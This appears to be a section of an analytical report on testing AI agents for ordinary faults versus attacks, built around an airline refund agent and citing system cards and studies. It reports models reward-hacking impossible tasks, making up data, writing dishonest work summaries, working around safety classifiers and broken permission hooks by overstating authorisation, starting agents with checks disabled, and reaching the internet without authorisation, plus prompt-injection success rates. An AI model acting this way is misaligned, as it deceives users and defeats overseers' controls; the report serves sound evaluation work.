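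The case for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The evidence is incomplete because only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to analyse. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events.

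The order of events can strongly affect how an agent behaves. For example, if a conversation is shortened after a refund times out, rather than before, the agent may lose the record of the uncertain refund. For the few events that matter most, the airline should test each order as a separate condition, which is practical because three events have only six possible orders. An agent can also fail in only some runs of the same test, so the airline must report the number of runs with the coverage figure.

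The airline can check its list of faults against production incidents. Suppose six of the last 20 incidents involved a fault that is not in the airline's plan. The list then covers about 70% of the incidents the airline notices, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. It probably covers a smaller share of all incidents, because staff are least likely to report the quiet failures that the plan leaves out.

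## What current evaluation and red-teaming cover and miss

Most published tests of agents measure whether the agents finish tasks or resist attackers. Tests of ordinary failures come mainly from researchers, and only some are used more widely. The leading developers now test their models on impossible tasks, but tests of uncertain writes, such as a refund whose confirmation never arrives, are still largely confined to research.

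The table below compares five sources of evidence. *System cards* are the reports developers publish about their tests of a new model. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of security risks. The last column draws on *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), a review of 157 open-source agent projects.

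| Failure | Widely used agent benchmarks | Research benchmarks with planted faults | System cards (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Security red-teaming | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outage | Not planned | ToolMaze, AgentFaultBench | OpenAI has used broken browsing tools | Only if an attacker causes it | Scattered examples |
| Quiet wrong data | Not planned | ToolMaze, SSCBench, AgentCheck | Mostly as planted instructions | Forged or poisoned data | Not counted separately |
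| Uncertain write | Not planned | RetryBench | No section of its own | Outside the usual scope | Not counted separately |
| Impossible task | Some in OSWorld | ImpossibleBench, Unfinished-Bench | Yes, with rates | Outside the usual scope | Not counted separately |
| Harness bug | Only by accident | Harness-Bench, in part | Some cases found by monitoring | Flaws an attacker can use | Conventional tests in 87.3% |
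| Fault passed between agents | Not planned | MAS-FIRE | No section of its own | On OWASP's list for agents | Scattered examples |

Some of these gaps are no one's fault. Anthropic can test whether its model reports a failed refund honestly, but it can't test whether a particular airline's payment service recognises a repeated key. Only the airline can test that, and it has little reason to publish the result.

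### Benchmarks that reward finishing

The agent benchmarks that developers report mostly test whether agents complete tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a long capabilities chapter that includes SWE-bench Pro (fixing problems in real software), Terminal-Bench (working through a command line), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) and Toolathlon (using many software tools). None of the fault benchmarks in the table appears among the chapter's headings.

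The faults in a coding benchmark are in the software the agent has to repair. The agent expects them, and its own tools are supposed to work. An agent can be very good at finding a bug in a payment program and still mishandle a payment tool that stops responding.

OSWorld is a partial exception because it tests whether an agent can recognise when to stop. In the original 2024 version, 30 of the 369 tasks were infeasible, and the agent had to recognise this to pass them. These tasks have little effect on the total score, since an agent that never gave up could still score 92%.

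Scores on these benchmarks are now high enough that the remaining failures deserve more attention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1 and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. On the other 58.7% of those projects, the agent might have explained what it could not do or handed over a broken file as finished work. The score is the same in both cases, although a client would care a great deal about the difference.

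Benchmarks also contain unplanned faults, such as changed websites, service outages, and wrong answer keys. Designers reasonably try to remove these, because models can't be compared fairly if their scores depend on whether a website was working that day. But removing them also makes the environment less like the one in which agents work. A benchmark can compare models fairly and still include faults if it injects them deliberately and keeps a fault-free version of each task.

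### What system cards report

System cards cover failure better than the benchmarks do, but not always under the heading a reader would expect. The "agentic safety" chapter in the card for Fable 5.1 has two parts, on malicious use and on prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent will read), both of which involve someone who wants to cause harm. The results on ordinary failure are in the alignment chapter, which covers misleading users, making up information and trying to win credit by unintended means.

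The most detailed figures on impossible tasks concern Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of April 7. Two pages of notes on that card, *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, give the share of impossible tasks on which the model "hacked", or got a pass by some means other than doing what was asked:

| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
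| Coding | No added instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Tells the model not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Tells the model not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better in every row, and the instruction helped it much more than it helped the older one. For Opus 4.6 on screen tasks, the rate was higher with the instruction than without it. The difference may be chance, but it is no evidence that the instruction worked. A deployer who adds "don't cheat" to a prompt should therefore test its effect on the model in use.

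A customer also needs to know what the model does when it doesn't hack, which these rates don't measure. In 80% of the impossible coding tasks, Mythos Preview didn't hack when told not to. In those runs it may have reported the obstacle clearly, stopped without explanation or kept trying until the run ended. *Reward Hacking* also reports that the model made up input data and retried failed actions hundreds of times. These behaviours wouldn't necessarily count as hacks, but either could cause an agent to mishandle a refund.

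Later releases have kept and widened this kind of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes alignment tests that now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model was much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. The November card for Fable 5.2 has a section on impossible tasks, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AWS recommends that deployers turn incidents into tests, and at least one developer now does this.

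OpenAI has gone further on broken tools. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes training tasks in which the company disabled a browsing tool or made it return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. OpenAI also tested its models on questions about images after removing the images. The older model o3 gave confident answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The drop shows that a developer can easily test whether a model admits it can't complete a task, and that training can make it do so much more often. But a missing image is a simple and usually obvious fault, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would treat a stale fare.

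Honesty about finished work has improved as well. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's analysis of the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6% of that model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A safe stop requires orderly records as well as an honest summary.

#### What monitoring adds

Some of the best evidence in these cards comes from use rather than tests. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use a new model before release. With Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or "broken permission hooks", sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A permission hook is harness code that checks whether an action is allowed. When it breaks, the agent faces a refusal like the one from the airline agent's refund tool, except that this refusal is a mistake. In very rare cases, the model also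 started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but the denominator includes every completion in which nothing was broken. If a hook broke in one completion out of 20,000, or 0.005%, a model that worked around every broken hook would still do so in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The figure is a good guide to how often Anthropic's staff will see the behaviour, but it gives almost no information about what the model does once a hook has failed. A tester could measure that by deliberately breaking the hook in a few hundred runs and counting how often the model works around it.

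The clear advantage of monitoring over staged tests is that the agent is doing real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a result from the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

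cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is fair, and it matters for failure tests, because an agent that suspects a test could be either more or less careful than usual. Until somebody measures the direction, low rates of destructive action in an audit deserve less confidence than similar rates from monitored use.

### What red-teaming looks for

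Security guidance assumes an adversary, and this shapes which failures it includes. According to Dai and colleagues, OWASP's list for language-model applications highlights prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure handling of the model's output, leaks of sensitive information and risks from suppliers.

Of these, *excessive agency* comes closest to ordinary failure. It means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. OWASP counts the resulting damage whatever caused the model's error, including a badly written prompt with no attacker involved. The remedies also help with or without an attacker. If the airline's refund tool can pay no more than $50 without a supervisor, the limit protects against both a thief and an agent that has misread a fare. But the guidance is about limiting harm, and it doesn't cover testing what the agent tells the customer when the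 refund tool is offline.

OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, adds *cascading failures*, in which one fault spreads from agent to agent and grows. These failures can start with an attack or an invented fact. This is the only row of the table where security guidance clearly includes non-malicious faults, possibly because a false claim in a group of agents does the same damage whoever started it.

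Government institutes have concentrated on attacks too. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of whether planted text could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks that it developed with British counterparts succeeded 81% of the time, versus 11% for the strongest existing attack. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

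The gap between the old and new attacks suggests that failure tests with an outdated set of faults could also make an agent look safer than it is.

Developers have since put a great deal of effort into testing for prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the results of a one-week public bounty for people who could hijack the model. Digital Applied gives the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding agents, in which attackers change their approach in response to what the model does, as 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. These cards' summaries include no similarly precise measure of recovery from a payment timeout, although a timeout doesn't adapt to the model, so the test would be easier to build.

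### Tests in 157 open-source projects

The third group that tests agents is developers who build products on top of the models. Dai and colleagues studied what these developers make public. They sampled GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a mark of popularity) in May 2026. Each project had to use a language model and let it act on something, for example by running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. About two thirds of the sample were software-engineering agents, coding assistants or general-purpose assistants.

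Reviewers read the documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded four kinds of testing:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The categories overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100%, and the third category is broad enough to include adversarial tests as well.

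None of the four categories is specifically for failure tests. A test in which a tool times out could count as a conventional test or an evaluation, and a project could have hundreds of either without testing a timeout. The 87.3% figure therefore shows that most developers test their code, but not how many test what happens when a tool breaks. Measurements of the harness code in ten well-known agents showed that even projects with tests often don't test error recovery.

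The examples show that some developers test how their software handles failures. OpenHands has tests for cleaning up its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which the agent runs commands. They cover stale sandboxes and failed attempts to pause a sandbox. Browser Use has tests for detecting an agent that repeats the same actions. Gemini CLI has tests of whether the agent recovers when the sandbox gives it too few permissions and whether it avoids destructive commands. It also has evaluations of longer behaviour, such as handing part of a task to another agent. These are the right kind of test, but the study can't show how common they are.

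Dai and colleagues judged that in 45 projects, text from an untrusted source could influence a later action, such as a command or a disclosure of data. Of those projects, 97.8% had no test for such influence, which matches 44 out of 45. So the low figure for adversarial tests isn't simply due to projects that don't need them.

Few developers in these projects test for prompt injection at all, which is evidence against the idea that they neglect ordinary failures because attacks take up all their time. They are more likely to have built a safeguard than to have tested one under adverse conditions. Among the 148 projects whose agents can run commands on the host computer, 92.6% have some form of approval or authorisation, and 69.6% have a sandbox.

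An approval step can also fail. The approver may be away, the program that requests approval may crash, or the approval may arrive after the agent has moved on. Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful action have a test that fails if somebody removes the required check. Such a test would catch a developer deleting the check by mistake. To cover ordinary faults, the tester should also leave the check in place but make it unreachable. The agent should then wait or stop, and a harness that treats no answer as approval would fail the test.

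The study has several limits, most of which its researchers acknowledge. They recorded whether a test or safeguard existed but did not check that it worked. They used a language model to help find and summarise the material, although people checked the results. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed. The popular open-source projects the study covered may differ from the agents that banks and airlines use.

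Public repositories also don't show private testing. A company may keep its failure tests internal because they contain customer records or would reveal how to break its product. The 5.1% includes only projects with visible adversarial tests, so the share of projects tested this way must be at least that high.

### Whether an attacker is the worst case

Someone who has paid for a thorough red-team exercise might reasonably ask why they also need failure tests. Attackers choose the most harmful input and the worst possible moment to use it, whereas faults happen by chance, so an agent that withstands attackers should also withstand faults.

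The logic is sound under three conditions. Let *A* be the set of things that the attacker can make happen, and let *L*(*f*) be the loss when *f* happens. If the tester has found the largest loss in *A*, then for any ordinary fault *g* that belongs to *A*,

*L*(*g*) ≤ max *L*(*f*), over all *f* in *A*

The attacker must be able to cause the fault, the tester must score the fault and the attack by the same loss, and the search must have found the worst attack.

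Corrupted tool output meets the first condition, since a forged fare and a stale one can both be $240. If the red team scores the run by comparing the refund with the true fare, the test also meets the second condition. Much the same is true of badly formed data, since a harness that withstands a deliberate attempt to crash its parser will probably also handle model output with a missing line.

A lost confirmation usually fails the first condition. In most agent red-teaming, the attacker can add or change text that the agent reads. A lost confirmation is the absence of text, so an instruction hidden in a booking's notes field can't create one.

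How well red-teaming covers failure paths depends on how powerful an attacker the tester assumes. Testers normally assume an attacker who doesn't control the network, and those exercises don't replace failure tests. Cryptographers, however, often analyse payment and login systems on the assumption that the attacker controls the network and can block, delay or repeat any message. A red team with those powers could cause outages, late writes and duplicate requests, so its exercise would include most of the tests that a failure programme needs. An airline could test for both attacks and failures in one exercise by giving its red team control of the connection to the payment service.

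Even that would not meet the second condition unless the scoring changed. Suppose somebody plants an instruction to refund $900 to a stranger while the real refund tool is down. If the agent ignores the instruction, the attack success rate is zero, whether the agent truthfully tells the customer that the airline still owes her $60 or falsely tells her that the money is on its way.

The evidence suggests that resistance to attack does not guarantee good handling of faults. In the AgentCheck experiments, five agents passed 92% of the security scenarios but 48% of those with outdated or contradictory data. Between versions of a model, one can also improve while the other gets worse. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment but was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection without safeguards. Opus 5.5 is much less likely to take actions that are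 hard to reverse, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested when run without the safeguards used in production.

These comparisons are enough to reject the assumption that one score can substitute for the other, though none is a well-controlled experiment. Refusing a malicious user is a different skill from ignoring planted text, and the AgentCheck scenarios may have been harder in one category.

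Defences against attack might make some failures worse. Suppose the payment service times out and returns the message "Do not resend. Check the refund list first." An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may ignore the message and refund the customer twice. The risk is plausible because four of the six models that Woo and colleagues tested did worse when advice came in the tool's result than when it came in the user's message.

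Testing attacks only when the tools work, and tool failures only when there is no attacker, would also miss attacks that exploit a failure. When the refund tool is down, the agent starts looking for another way to pay. It would then be much more likely to follow a planted note offering "the backup refund page" than if the tool were working.

People who test for attacks can run into ordinary faults themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

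### The case for testing attacks first

A team with a limited budget might still be right to test attacks first. An attacker can try again after each failure, as the 25 attempts in the US institute's tests showed, and can share a working method with others. Unlike a broken cache, an attacker can also seek out the customer with the largest refund. The damage from an attack has no natural limit, whereas most ordinary faults in a refund system cost about as much as a refund.

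Ordinary engineering also helps more with faults. Retries, idempotency keys and daily reconciliation protect the airline whether or not anybody has tested the agent. Many faults are also obvious when they happen. If the refund tool is down, customers complain, and the airline can pay them the next day.

The earlier example allows a rough comparison, since the four faults in the airline's ranked list could cost it up to $13,550 per 100,000 conversations. If each successful hijacking costs $900, 16 of them in the same number of conversations would cost more. An airline whose agent reads messages from the public could easily expect 16 attempts, and without good defences some would succeed. An agent that reads only the airline's own records might face almost none.

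But the comparison leaves out faults that nobody sees. The airline can fix an outage after the first complaint, but it may overpay refunds for months before an accountant checks. The comparison also leaves out rare disasters, which don't require an attacker. According to PocketOS's founder, an agent deleted the company's production database after its login details failed to match.

Ordinary failures are common. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 discussions among agent developers, up to July 2025. Problems with ending a task, such as endless loops, made up 25.6% of the challenges identified, and problems with tools, including usage limits and permission errors, made up 14%. The discussions took place mostly during development, so these shares don't measure how often deployed agents fail. They do suggest that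 developers will encounter looping agents or refused permissions long before they encounter a skilled attacker.

Whether to test attacks or faults first depends on what the agent reads and what it can do. Attacks should be funded first if the agent reads text from strangers and can move money, while faults should come first if it works on trusted records. Since a harness test with a stand-in model costs almost nothing to run, most teams can run some failure tests before the red team finishes.

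### What deployers may be doing in private

Banks, airlines and large software companies may already test their agents on failures more thoroughly than public evidence suggests. Many of them have run fault injection on ordinary software for years, and the same teams can use products already on sale to put a proxy in front of an agent's tools and simulate failures.

AWS advises customers to keep a failure-test suite for every agent, track its pass rate over time and review the scenarios every quarter. It rates the risk of not doing so as high. It also warns against testing only the happy path, and against testing failures only in isolated units, where agents never coordinate. The advice addresses several rows of the table that security guidance covers only lightly, including lost and duplicated messages between agents.

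This advice comes from AWS, which sells the testing tools it recommends, and it doesn't show what customers have actually done. Its warning against testing only the happy path suggests that AWS thinks some customers do this, but nobody outside these companies can tell how many.

An airline choosing an agent can ask the supplier which faults it injects, at which points, over how many runs, and how often the agent stopped safely or reported something false. It can also ask for results on the same tasks without faults. If the supplier provides only a benchmark score and a red-team report, the airline will know how well the agent finishes tasks and resists attacks, but it will have to run its own test of how the agent handles a refund-system outage.
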